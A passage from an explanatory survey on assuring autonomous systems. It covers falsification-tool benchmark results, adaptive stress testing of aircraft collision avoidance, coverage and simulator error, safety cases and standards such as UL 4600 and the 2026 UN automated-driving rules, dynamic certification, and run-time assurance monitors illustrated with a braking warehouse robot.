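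The table shows three requirements for the simulated car, all with the same fixed input format. "Speed" limits the car to 120 for 20 seconds. "Speed and engine" requires the car to stay below 50 for its first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. "Gear" requires the car to stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those attempts.

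| Tool | How it chooses inputs | Speed | Speed and engine | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | uniformly at random | 0 | 10 (472) | 10 (48) |
| ARIsTEO | searches an approximate model | 0 | 4 (982) | 10 (31) |
| ATheNA | adds hints written by engineers | 0 | 9 (294) | 10 (119) |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning with feedback during the run | 10 (31) | 10 (53) | 10 (23) |
| FlexiFal | decision tree trained on earlier runs | no result | 10 (265) | 10 (103) |
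| ForeSee | searches parts of the requirement separately | 8 (473) | 10 (252) | 10 (40) |
| GLLMPro | asks a large language model | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 10 (161) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | statistical model of the score | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) | 10 (37) |

Guidance made the greatest difference on the speed-limit requirement. Random sampling found no failure in ten attempts totalling 15,000 simulations, while CRLFal needed about 31 simulations per attempt. On the gear requirement, random sampling was faster than three of the seven tools. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, and the figures are not strictly comparable. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per attempt, whereas Ψ-TaLiRo's 1,500 had to cover all the requirements for the car. ATheNA used hints that its engineers wrote after studying the inside of each model, which a tester may not be able to do.

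The number of simulations also doesn't fully measure how much computation a tool needs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the tool falsify needed only one simulation on some problems in the 2019 competition, but that it had to be trained first. The survey recommended comparing running times as well. The 2026 competition still did not, partly because the teams used different computers.

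GLLMPro succeeded on the first simulation because a language model given inputs named "throttle" and "brake" and a limit on speed can work out that full throttle is a good choice. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with their own tool, which was not in the competition. When they hid the names and the requirement, a small model needed about 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the names and requirement included, it always succeeded and needed 1.4 on average. Their full tool, with a stronger model, matched or beat the best 2025 competition results on 14 of 21 requirements, although they allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt. It found no failures in any attempt on four others, including the fourth-gear requirement, where the score stays at fixed levels. Each step took about 82 seconds on the car model, so the approach makes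 most sense when simulations are slow. The benchmarks have been public for years, so the language models' training data may have included them.

The competition's models include a fuel controller, a pacemaker, a magnet held in position by a neural network, and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, but no complete autonomous vehicle. The results show that search can find failures efficiently in such models, but Sifakis and Harel's argument requires more than this.

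### Looking for the most likely failure

A falsification tool may return a failure that would hardly ever happen. If a pedestrian can move in any direction at any moment, the search will eventually find a case where the pedestrian leaps in front of the robot too late for any controller to stop it. Engineers learn little from such a failure. Adaptive stress testing uses a model of how probable each disturbance is to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

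At every time step, the search chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another vehicle's manoeuvre, and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of their probability. A run that ends without a failure receives a heavy penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total reward. For example, a collision that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about −6.9. This is higher than the score of about −9.0 for a collision that needs three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 20, because their joint probability is only 1 in 8,000.

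Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and runs more simulations on branches that have given good results, while still trying less-explored ones. The method uses the step-by-step structure of a run, whereas many falsification tools choose the entire input at once.

They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, as part of the team that validated the system for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The simulator contained models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, and much of its internal state was hidden from the search. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search therefore picks a seed at each step, which is a number that determines the output of the simulator's random number generators. The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same encounter, so the search can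 return to a promising one without access to the internal state.

Lee and colleagues looked for near mid-air collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulations and searched for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This comparison is useful when a new system replaces one with a good record, because the new system can perform better overall but be more dangerous in some situations. They reported their results to the developers, who could use them to revise the system and assess its risks.

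This work complements the proofs by Jeannin and colleagues, which covered every encounter in a model with two aircraft that never turn. The stress tests could include a third aircraft and imperfect sensors, but they covered only the encounters that the search reached. Their ranking of failures also depends on the assumed probabilities. If pilots ignore advice more often than the model assumes, the most likely failure in simulation may not be the most likely one in flight. The most likely path also does not give the total risk, which may come mainly from thousands of less likely paths.

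### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that none exists. One benchmark in the competition is a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. No tool tested on it in 2026 found a failure, and neither did random sampling. But Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also list the 2025 result of FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026. FReaK found a violation of the same requirement in all ten attempts, after about 45 simulations on average.

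One reply is to estimate how much of the input space could still contain failures. Part-X, a method within Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the space into regions, fits a statistical model of the score in each, and computes a 95 per cent confidence upper bound on the share of inputs that break the requirement. A search that finds no failures would then still be informative, because the bound would indicate whether failures could make up as much as one in ten inputs or at most one in a million.

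The published bounds do not yet justify that much trust. For one requirement on the spacing of five cars, Part-X found no failure and gave an upper bound of zero, but CRLFal and ForeSee each broke the requirement in eight of ten attempts. The bound could still be nearly right if the failures occupy a very small share of the space. Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for the second-gear requirement in the fixed input format, but failures there are too common for the same explanation. Random sampling broke this requirement after about 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of the inputs cause a failure, and Part-X itself had found failures in all ten attempts. A flat score may be part of the reason for the zero bound, because it gives the statistical model little information. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth.

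### Covering options and ranges

Another reply to the same objection is to plan the tests so that testers can state exactly what they have covered. For discrete options, combinatorial coverage requires every combination of a few settings to appear in at least one test. Suppose the floor is dry or wet, the light is day or night, and the robot is empty or full. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of settings:

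| Test | Floor | Light | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | empty |
| 2 | dry | night | full |
| 3 | wet | day | full |
| 4 | wet | night | empty |

If the robot fails whenever the floor is wet and it is dark, test 4 reveals the fault. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of options. For the ten conditions with five settings each that produced 9,765,625 combinations, fifty tests are enough to include every pair. However, no test above has a full robot on a wet floor in the dark, so the tests miss any fault that needs all three settings. Testers can cover every group of three instead, but for the ten conditions this takes at least 125 tests and may still miss a fault that needs four settings.

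Continuous variables such as speed and slope need designed experiments, in which testers choose a few well-spaced values, measure the outcome and fit a curve. If the robot needs 0.4 metres to stop from 2 m/s, 3.6 metres from 6 m/s and 10 metres from 10 m/s, a quadratic curve predicts 6.4 metres from 8 m/s. Nine tests, one for each combination of three speeds and three loads, can also show whether extra weight matters more at high speed. Testers can then run these nine tests for each of the four rows in the table, which gives 36 tests that cover options and ranges together.

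The curve is reliable only if the behaviour is smooth between the measured points, and a mode switch can break that smoothness. If testers know about the switch, they can treat the mode as another discrete option and fit a separate curve for each mode. If the switch is hidden in a neural network, they may not know that they need separate curves.

Machine-learning researchers have proposed other measures for this case, including neural coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal activity the tests have exercised. Zheng and colleagues consider neural coverage, accuracy and input diversity limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) found that no framework existed for judging how thorough the various new techniques are. The coverage criteria that Sifakis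 and Harel call for are therefore available for listed options and smooth ranges, but much less available for learned perception.

### When the simulator is wrong

Every result so far depends on the simulator, just as a proof depends on its model. Search can make the simulator's errors matter more, because it pushes the system towards extreme conditions, where the simulator's builders probably had the least data.

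A false failure is fairly easy to deal with. Engineers can replay it on the real robot, with a foam block as the obstacle, and correct the simulator if the robot behaves differently. Similarly, when a failure in ARIsTEO's approximate model does not occur in the original simulator, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. The organisers of ARCH-COMP found that some failures reported by FalCAuN, a tool that evaluates signals only at separate moments, were not failures when checked against the full signal.

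False passes are more dangerous because they give engineers no failing run to replay. Engineers have to compare simulated and field runs under the same conditions, including runs that went well. Suppose that in fifty such pairs the simulated gap never differs from the measured one by more than 0.3 metres at any moment. If this error bound holds elsewhere, a simulated score of +0.6 for the gap requirement means at least +0.3 on the real robot, but a simulated score of +0.2 could be a failure on the real robot. The robustness score therefore shows which simulated passes could be due to simulator error.

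The argument fails near a mode switch. If the robot brakes when it has less than 1.5 metres of clearance and steers otherwise, an error of one centimetre near that threshold can completely change its path, and the earlier agreement to within 0.3 metres no longer applies. Cameras add another difficulty because a simulated image can have every object in the right place but lack the reflection on a glass door that confuses the real network.

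Field runs are also scarcest in dangerous situations, where comparing them with the simulator matters most. Testers can brake a robot on a dry floor hundreds of times, but they can't send it at full speed towards a person to check the simulator. They can use dummies, lower speeds and recordings of near misses, but then someone has to argue that the simulator's accuracy in those cases carries over to cases too dangerous to test.

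## Arguing safety case by case

An argument that a simulator is accurate enough, or that a real floor satisfies the assumptions of a proof, is already part of an assurance case. A complete case starts from a claim such as "this robot is safe enough to carry parts around this warehouse". Supporters of the approach want the developer of a novel system to write an assurance case because nobody yet knows enough to write a good checklist.

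Checklists are based on experience. Regulators can set a stopping distance for car brakes because engineers have spent more than a century learning how brakes fail. Nobody has comparable experience with neural networks that detect obstacles, and rules written for earlier machines may cover the steering column in detail but omit training data. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes assurance cases as suited to technology with too short a record in safety-critical use. The developer knows the new system best, so the developer should explain why it is acceptable, and other people should look for flaws in the explanation.

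Fixed measures can also mislead. In California, developers of driverless cars report how often a human had to take over, and people use these figures to rank the developers unofficially. NCC Group, a security consultancy, objects that the figures depend on how aggressively a firm tests and what it counts as a safety-critical takeover, so a good figure can hide brittle behaviour. A firm that claims to be "safer than a human driver" should have to break the claim down, for instance by type of accident, and support each part.

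An assurance case also gives proofs and tests a common purpose. Tate (2019) writes that "a pile of evidence is not an argument" in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. He thinks the traditional sources of evidence, such as exhaustive tests and designed experiments, are inadequate for autonomous systems, and that run-time monitors interact with the main software in ways that need their own tests. He therefore counts a new test method as progress if it helps somebody make a convincing assurance case.

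### From oil platforms to argument diagrams

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and British regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Nuclear operators already worked under a similar system. Cullen wanted platform operators to work out for themselves what could go wrong, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a broken rule.

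Early safety cases were long prose documents whose arguments were hard to follow. During the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The London consultancy Adelard developed a simpler scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), based partly on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people reason in law, science and daily life.

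| Role | In GSN | In CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author wants to establish | goal | claim | The robot stops before every obstacle |
| Why the lower statements support the higher one | strategy | argument | To stop, the robot must see, decide and brake |
| What supports the lowest statements | solution | evidence | Records of brake tests |
| Where the statement applies | context | part of the claim | A dry, level warehouse floor |
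| What the author takes for granted | assumption | a further claim | Nobody has altered the brakes |

GSN marks an unsupported goal with a small diamond, so a reviewer can see where the argument is incomplete. Both notations only organise an argument, so a well-organised diagram can still present a weak one.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, say that a case for an autonomous system should at least explain what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust people need to place in it, whether it deserves enough trust for a first deployment, and whether it will still deserve that trust as surroundings, threats and faults change.

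### A case for the braking robot

Suppose the robot delivers parts at up to 2 m/s. As in the first example, it brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and makes a decision at least every half second. The top claim is that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle in its operating domain, which is one warehouse with a dry, level floor and loads of up to 50 kilograms. Three subclaims support this claim, each with one piece of hypothetical evidence.

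| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Perception: the robot reports every obstacle within 3 m and never overstates the distance by more than 0.2 m | 10,000 recorded approaches to objects from the warehouse, with no late report and no larger error |
| Control: the robot accelerates only if the reported gap, less 0.2 m, passes the safe-distance test, and otherwise brakes | The braking proof, with a check that the installed software follows the proven rule |
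| Braking: full braking slows the robot by at least 2 m/s² everywhere in the domain | 200 stops with a full load and worn tyres on every floor surface, the weakest at 2.3 m/s² |

The figures in the safety case must be consistent with each other. At 2 m/s, the safe-distance test requires 2.69 metres. Measurement error raises this to 2.89 metres, which is still within the 3 metres at which the robot must report an obstacle. If the warehouse manager asks for 2.5 m/s, the test requires about 3.6 metres, and the perception subclaim is then too weak even though the camera has not changed. An engineer can use the case to see which evidence is no longer sufficient at the new speed.

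Separate subclaims also help to locate a failure. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, lists several reasons why a vehicle might hit a tree. It may fail to see the tree, fail to recognise it, fail to treat trees as impassable, plan a bad path, or hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. Testers need instruments inside the software to tell these causes apart. Tate considers this essential, because a system that behaves well for the right reasons is more likely to behave well in situations nobody tested.

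A reviewer now notices that the recordings include no glass doors, and that the network may give the distance to whatever is behind one. This is a defeater, a stated reason to doubt part of the case. The engineers answer it by adding an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, and making the controller use the shorter of the two distances. They then record 500 approaches to the warehouse's glass doors, and the robot reports every door in time. They could also have kept the robot out of the corridors with glass doors, but that would have made it less useful. Bloomfield and colleagues would recommend checking, with experimental data where possible, whether the camera and the ultrasonic sensor fail at the same time, instead of assuming that they fail independently.

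Ten thousand clean recordings also can't prove a claim about every case, so a careful developer would claim a failure rate instead. If perception fails in at most 10 of every 100,000 approaches and the brakes in at most 1, and the control software follows the proven rule, the robot hits an obstacle in at most 11. The number of recordings needed to support such a rate is a separate statistical question.

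Developers can take the structure of a safety case from existing templates. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for Britain's defence research laboratory. It provides argument templates for systems with learned components. *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots* applies the same idea to inspection robots.

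### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that safety cases needed more emphasis on reasoning and evidence to be robust. In 2020 Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a stricter way of writing safety cases, called Assurance 2.0.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main demand is that each step between claims be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are. A typical safety argument, "We have dealt with every hazard on our list, so the robot is safe," fails this test because the list may be incomplete. The author can repair it by adding a side-claim that the list contains every hazard that matters. That claim needs its own support, such as a record of who searched for hazards and how. Some doubt about the list remains, but a reviewer can now find it and ask about it.

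The braking theorem makes the step from the robot's subclaims to the top claim deductive only if the robot can still stop when it first has to deal with the obstacle. If somebody puts a crate down one metre in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s, all three subclaims can be true and the robot can still hit the crate. The case therefore needs a side-claim that nothing will appear too close ahead for the robot to stop, which a painted lane and a rule for warehouse staff might support.

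Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building arguments from five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, splitting a claim into parts, replacing a claim with one about something equivalent, calculating a result, and bringing in evidence. For the robot, replacing a claim about the physical machine with one about the mathematical model requires a side-claim that the model is accurate enough, supported by measurements of the real brakes.

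Evidence is the exception to the deductive rule, because no finite set of measurements guarantees a general claim. Whoever writes the safety case therefore separates what was measured ("the weakest of 200 stops was 2.3 m/s²") from what the case needs ("braking is always at least 2 m/s²"), and must judge whether the first adequately supports the second. One useful test is to ask how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The results from the original 10,000 recordings would have been the same whether or not the network could detect glass, so they gave no support to the claim that it could detect glass doors.

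Defeaters stay in the file permanently, so later reviewers can see how each one was handled. The author may refute a defeater with further evidence, change the design, or accept the doubt as a documented residual risk. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the search for doubts can stop when it has been thorough enough for people to be confident that no new information would overturn the decision. They hope the search will counter authors' tendency to look for support. It is disputed whether reviewers can judge such a case reliably.

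### AMLAS and learned components

The perception subclaim is the hardest to support because it depends on a learned component. In 2021, researchers at York published a method for this part of the case, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces documents and a section of the argument in GSN.

1. Scoping: engineers take a safety requirement for the whole system and decide what the learned component must contribute. The robot has to stop in time, so the network has to report obstacles.
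2. Requirements: they turn this contribution into something measurable, such as a report within 3 metres, in any lighting the warehouse has.
3. Data: they specify what the training and test data must contain, then check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: they train the network, justify their choice of model and test it internally.
5. Verification: they test the finished network on data that played no part in its development.
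6. Deployment: they check the network inside the real robot, where the camera may sit lower than it did when the training images were taken, and plan how to watch for errors in use.

Engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. A good completeness check at the third stage should have found the missing glass doors before a reviewer did.

AMLAS sets out what developers need to show, but following it doesn't guarantee that a proof exists. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some algorithms, particularly for vision, may be inherently impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. A popular substitute is to prove that small changes to one particular input leave a network's answer unchanged, but they reject this as evidence that the whole system is robust. The fifth stage for the robot's camera will therefore rely mainly on test data.

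The method also starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system. Companion guidance from the University of York covers that larger task, including what happens when a system leaves its operating domain. The developer must define a minimum-risk strategy for that situation and show that the system follows it. The robot, for example, might stop and call a person when its wheels slip on a wet floor.

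### UL 4600 and the driverless-vehicle companies

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a critic of California's takeover counts, drafted much of it. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and software updates, as well as the people around it. It sets no test mileage or pass mark, and developers may write the safety case in any clear notation.

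The standard contains very long lists of topics, and the developer must address each one in the case or explain why it does not apply. This combines the two approaches, since the topics draw on accumulated experience and the developer decides how to address them. UL 4600 also requires independent assessment and indicators that show when a claim is proving false in service. For instance, if the robot measures a stop at 1.8 m/s², the braking subclaim has failed even if nothing was in the way.

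Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicle is proficient when everything works, that it is fail-safe when something breaks, that it continuously improves as the company learns from problems, that it is resilient against misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. In spring 2025 Aurora declared the case complete for the road between Dallas and Houston and began carrying freight there with nobody on board. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that its system did not need one.

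Waymo, the robotaxi company, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). It aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk, and it sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design and components, for example when a sensor fails. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, even when every part works. Operational hazards come from running the service, for example when a passenger leaves a door open. Waymo also assesses how credible the case itself is, including how well the evidence supports the claims. Both companies have published the structure of their arguments and a selection of the evidence, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check most of it.

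### Where the law requires a safety case

British law still requires safety cases for offshore installations and nuclear sites. The requirements for road vehicles are less settled. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself, and ministers must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case with their application. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, and the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government's code of practice for trials, which is guidance rather than law, already calls for a safety case.

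The largest change came on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The rules centre on the safety case, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and continue monitoring after sale. In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The system must still drive at least as well as a competent human.

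The same rules exist in two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. Countries that voted for it still have to take it through their own rule-making. China is drafting mandatory national standards on this basis, with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

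News reports disagree about when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, expected January 2027. His date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, Regulation No. 185, which the forum has adopted, is not yet in force as of early October 2026. Guidance for manufacturers and authorities on interpreting the rules is still in preparation.

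### Permission that widens with evidence

A safety case covers one use in one setting, so permission based on it can be equally narrow. Tate and colleagues, who proposed letting a drone fly first in light winds over flat ground, compare such permission to a driver's licence. A car licence shows that there is enough evidence to allow a certain kind of driving. It does not cover motorcycles, and nobody takes it as proof that the driver will never crash. A machine's licence would name the missions, the environments and how people should use the machine, and it would often cover the human and the machine as a team.

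A very limited first licence can be worth having if the system is useful within it. Experience in service then becomes evidence for a wider licence. Tate and colleagues want behaviour to be scored automatically throughout, against a written standard of good and bad outcomes. The scorer does not have to work out the best action. It can record getting stuck on rough ground as a bad outcome even when the best path is hard to choose. For the braking robot, a scorer could record the gap left after every stop. If the gap shrank over several months, that would be a warning, even while every stop still counted as a success.

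If a system that learns in service becomes less dependable, its operators may also have to narrow the uses its licence permits or reset it to its original state. Each change in requirements creates work both to alter the system and to renew the licence, because the old arguments may no longer apply.

Existing approval processes do not fit autonomous systems, as the US Navy's separate approvals for aircraft and pilots show. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that engineers clear an aircraft for flight on the understanding that a qualified pilot will fly it, and a commanding officer decides whether to trust that pilot's judgement when something goes wrong. In an autonomous aircraft, the software is part of the machine and also makes the pilot's decisions. Task-based certification deals with this by collecting evidence for one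 of the pilot's tasks at a time, such as landing or refuelling in the air.

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, treat certification as the continual revision of a list of permitted uses, each paired with a context. Their precedent is US drug approval, in which the regulator first allows a drug for limited uses under close supervision and widens approval as studies accumulate. Testing has three stages. Early tests examine models and parts of the system in the laboratory. Transitional tests put the system into difficult real conditions under tight control to find out where it fails. Confirmatory tests closely monitor the system as it operates under the terms of its certificate, partly because untrained users may want something different from what the designers built. Developers can move back a stage if what they learn requires it.

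Their example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its radio connection, and that may hit a delivery robot when it does. They model it with some probabilities left as symbols, as the braking proof does with the top speed, and ask which values are acceptable. Suppose the drone crosses twenty blocks per trip, loses its connection on each block with probability p, and has a 1 in 50 chance of hitting a robot in a forced landing. In a suburb where p is 1 in 10,000, it hits a robot on about 1 trip in 25,000. Among concrete city buildings where p is 1 in 200, it hits one on about 1 trip in 520. If the regulator tolerates a hit on 1 trip in 10,000, the drone may fly wherever p is below about 1 in 4,000, so it may fly in the suburb but not in the city. The designers can also reduce the risk, for instance by making the drone land on roofs, and apply for the city again.

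Permission that grows in this way resembles case law. A court decides one dispute on its facts, and later courts follow the decision when the facts are alike in the relevant respects. A certifier who has accepted an ultrasonic sensor for detecting glass doors in one warehouse could accept it in the next, after checking that the doors are similar. Tate and colleagues already count earlier certification of related claims as evidence. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) applies path dependence, the idea that earlier decisions shape later ones, to the law itself.

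Precedent is useful only if the reasons for earlier decisions are published, and companies publish little of their safety cases. Somebody must also recognise which differences between cases matter. For example, after a software update that adds a mode switch at 2.2 metres per second, the robot looks the same and works in the same warehouse, but the decision that approved the old version may no longer be a sound guide.

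## Limiting behaviour with monitors while the system runs

A safety case may need new evidence after every software update, because part of the argument concerns how the old software behaved. Run-time assurance can remove much of this work. Engineers leave the complex function, such as a learned planner in the robot, unverified and put a small monitor between it and the motors. If the planner's next command could lead to danger, the monitor blocks it and a simple fallback controller takes over. Engineers must verify the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch between them very thoroughly, but these stay the same when they retrain the planner.

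Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers. The safety proof allows for any command the planner might send, so it covers commands that no test has produced and does not become harder as the planner grows more complex. Developers can try a new planner on a real robot without risking a crash, or protect a robot whose planner is still learning by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues think neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees, so they see run-time assurance as a near-term route to certification. The complex function can even be a person. The US Air Force's F-16s already carry a system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

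Run-time verification, a related technique, in its narrow sense only compares a run with a stated requirement and reports any violation. If the robot must keep a gap of 2 metres, run-time verification records that the gap fell to 1.7 metres, while run-time assurance brakes before that happens. The checks that ModelPlex derives from a proof are run-time verification if they only raise an alarm, and part of run-time assurance if they can trigger the brakes. Slagel, White and colleagues use the term "run-time verification" more broadly in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, where it also covers monitoring that may go on to correct the system.

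### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

In 1998 Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and two colleagues described the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it is running. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its classic form, in which an advanced controller, built for performance, normally runs the machine. Two other components are certified in advance: a baseline controller that can keep the machine within a safe region, and a decision module that monitors the machine's state. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the machine might otherwise leave the safe region before the next check.

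The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces how this idea became an aviation standard. A 2013 study for the US Air Force's research laboratory called the idea run-time assurance. A 2015 study extended it to several levels of control in one aircraft, from the software that keeps the aircraft stable to the software that plans its mission. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first edition of the standard, for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), followed in 2021.

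Aviation authorities normally want evidence of how carefully a manufacturer developed each part of an aircraft's electronics. A neural network may be unable to meet the rules for this evidence, and the maker of a cheap commercial autopilot may have none. F3269-21 lets a developer use such parts if assured parts limit what they can do.

| Part | Task | In the braking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | does the main job | a learned planner that chooses the acceleration |
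| Input manager | checks data before the other assured parts use them | discards impossible readings and compares the wheel speed with the rate at which the gap shrinks |
| Safety monitor | detects behaviour that would lead out of the safe limits, and selects the source of commands | the safe-distance test |
| Recovery function | supplies commands that keep the system safe | full braking |
| Switch | passes on commands from exactly one source | connects the planner or the brakes |

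"Recovery function" is another name for the fallback controller. Everything in the table except the complex function needs assurance, to a level that depends on how much harm the complex function could do. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a function would have needed level A, the strictest in aviation, then the parts that limit it need level A too. Run-time assurance therefore keeps the same standard of evidence but applies it to software small enough to meet it. The fallback controller may perform worse than the planner, for instance by stopping when the planner would have steered round an obstacle, but it has to be safe wherever the planner operates.

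ASTM uses the term "coverage" for the conditions in which this protection works. A condition is covered only if some monitor can detect misbehaviour there and some fallback controller can deal with it. Suppose the robot's laser scanner works everywhere in the warehouse except a foggy cold store, and engineers have shown that the brakes work on level floors but not on the loading ramp. The coverage is then the level floors outside the cold store. The designer has to keep the robot within that area, or add a monitor for the cold store and a fallback for the ramp.

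The standard also distinguishes two limits. The system must never cross the outer limit, which for the robot is the obstacle's position. The inner limit is the threshold at which the fallback takes over. A system that stays between the two limits is still working as intended, even if the planner never gets control back. If it crosses the outer limit, run-time assurance has failed. To place the threshold, the designer has to add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

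F3269-21 tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. This is also sound practical advice. If a robot's planner keeps driving it at obstacles, the monitor will keep it safe, but the robot will spend much of its time braking.

### Acting one step early

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For the braking robot, these are the speeds and gaps that satisfy v² ≤ 2b(m − x), the invariant of the braking proof. Many states outside the set look harmless at first. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour and has not hit anything yet but can't avoid doing so.

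The faster robot from the proof has v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a decision period ε of 0.1 seconds. A monitor that let the planner continue whenever the current state is recoverable would have the same flaw as a controller that only compares the gap with the stopping distance. The robot could stop now, but perhaps not at the next decision.

The monitor therefore has to test where the system could be at the next decision. Phan and colleagues describe two checks. Every state the system can reach during the coming period must be safe, and every state it can reach at the end of the period must be recoverable. The robot needs only the second check because it never moves backwards, so it can't pass the obstacle and return within one period. A drone needs both checks because it could clip a cable and return to open air by the next decision.

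If the planner may choose any acceleration up to A, the worst case is full acceleration for the whole period. The second check is then the acceleration condition from the braking proof, which determined when the proven controller could accelerate. For this robot, it requires a gap of 11.4 metres. At larger gaps the unproven planner can choose its acceleration freely, and at smaller ones the monitor overrides it and the fallback brakes.

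A monitor can be less cautious if it checks the command the planner has actually sent. If the command is to hold speed at 10 m/s, the robot will cover 1 metre before the next decision and then need 10 metres to stop, so a gap of 11 metres is enough. In the algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues present, the monitor computes the state the proposed command would lead to and accepts the command only if that state is recoverable. This avoids some nuisance interventions, in which the monitor overrides the planner when there is no real danger.

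For many machines, nobody can write the recoverable set as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback controller from the next state and check that it safely reaches a state known to be safe from then on. For the robot, that state is standing still. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might end with it circling in clear airspace. Engineers only have to find a few such end states in advance, which is far easier than describing the whole recoverable set. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so errors in the model or the sensors matter more when the recovery takes a long time.

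### When the planner gets control back

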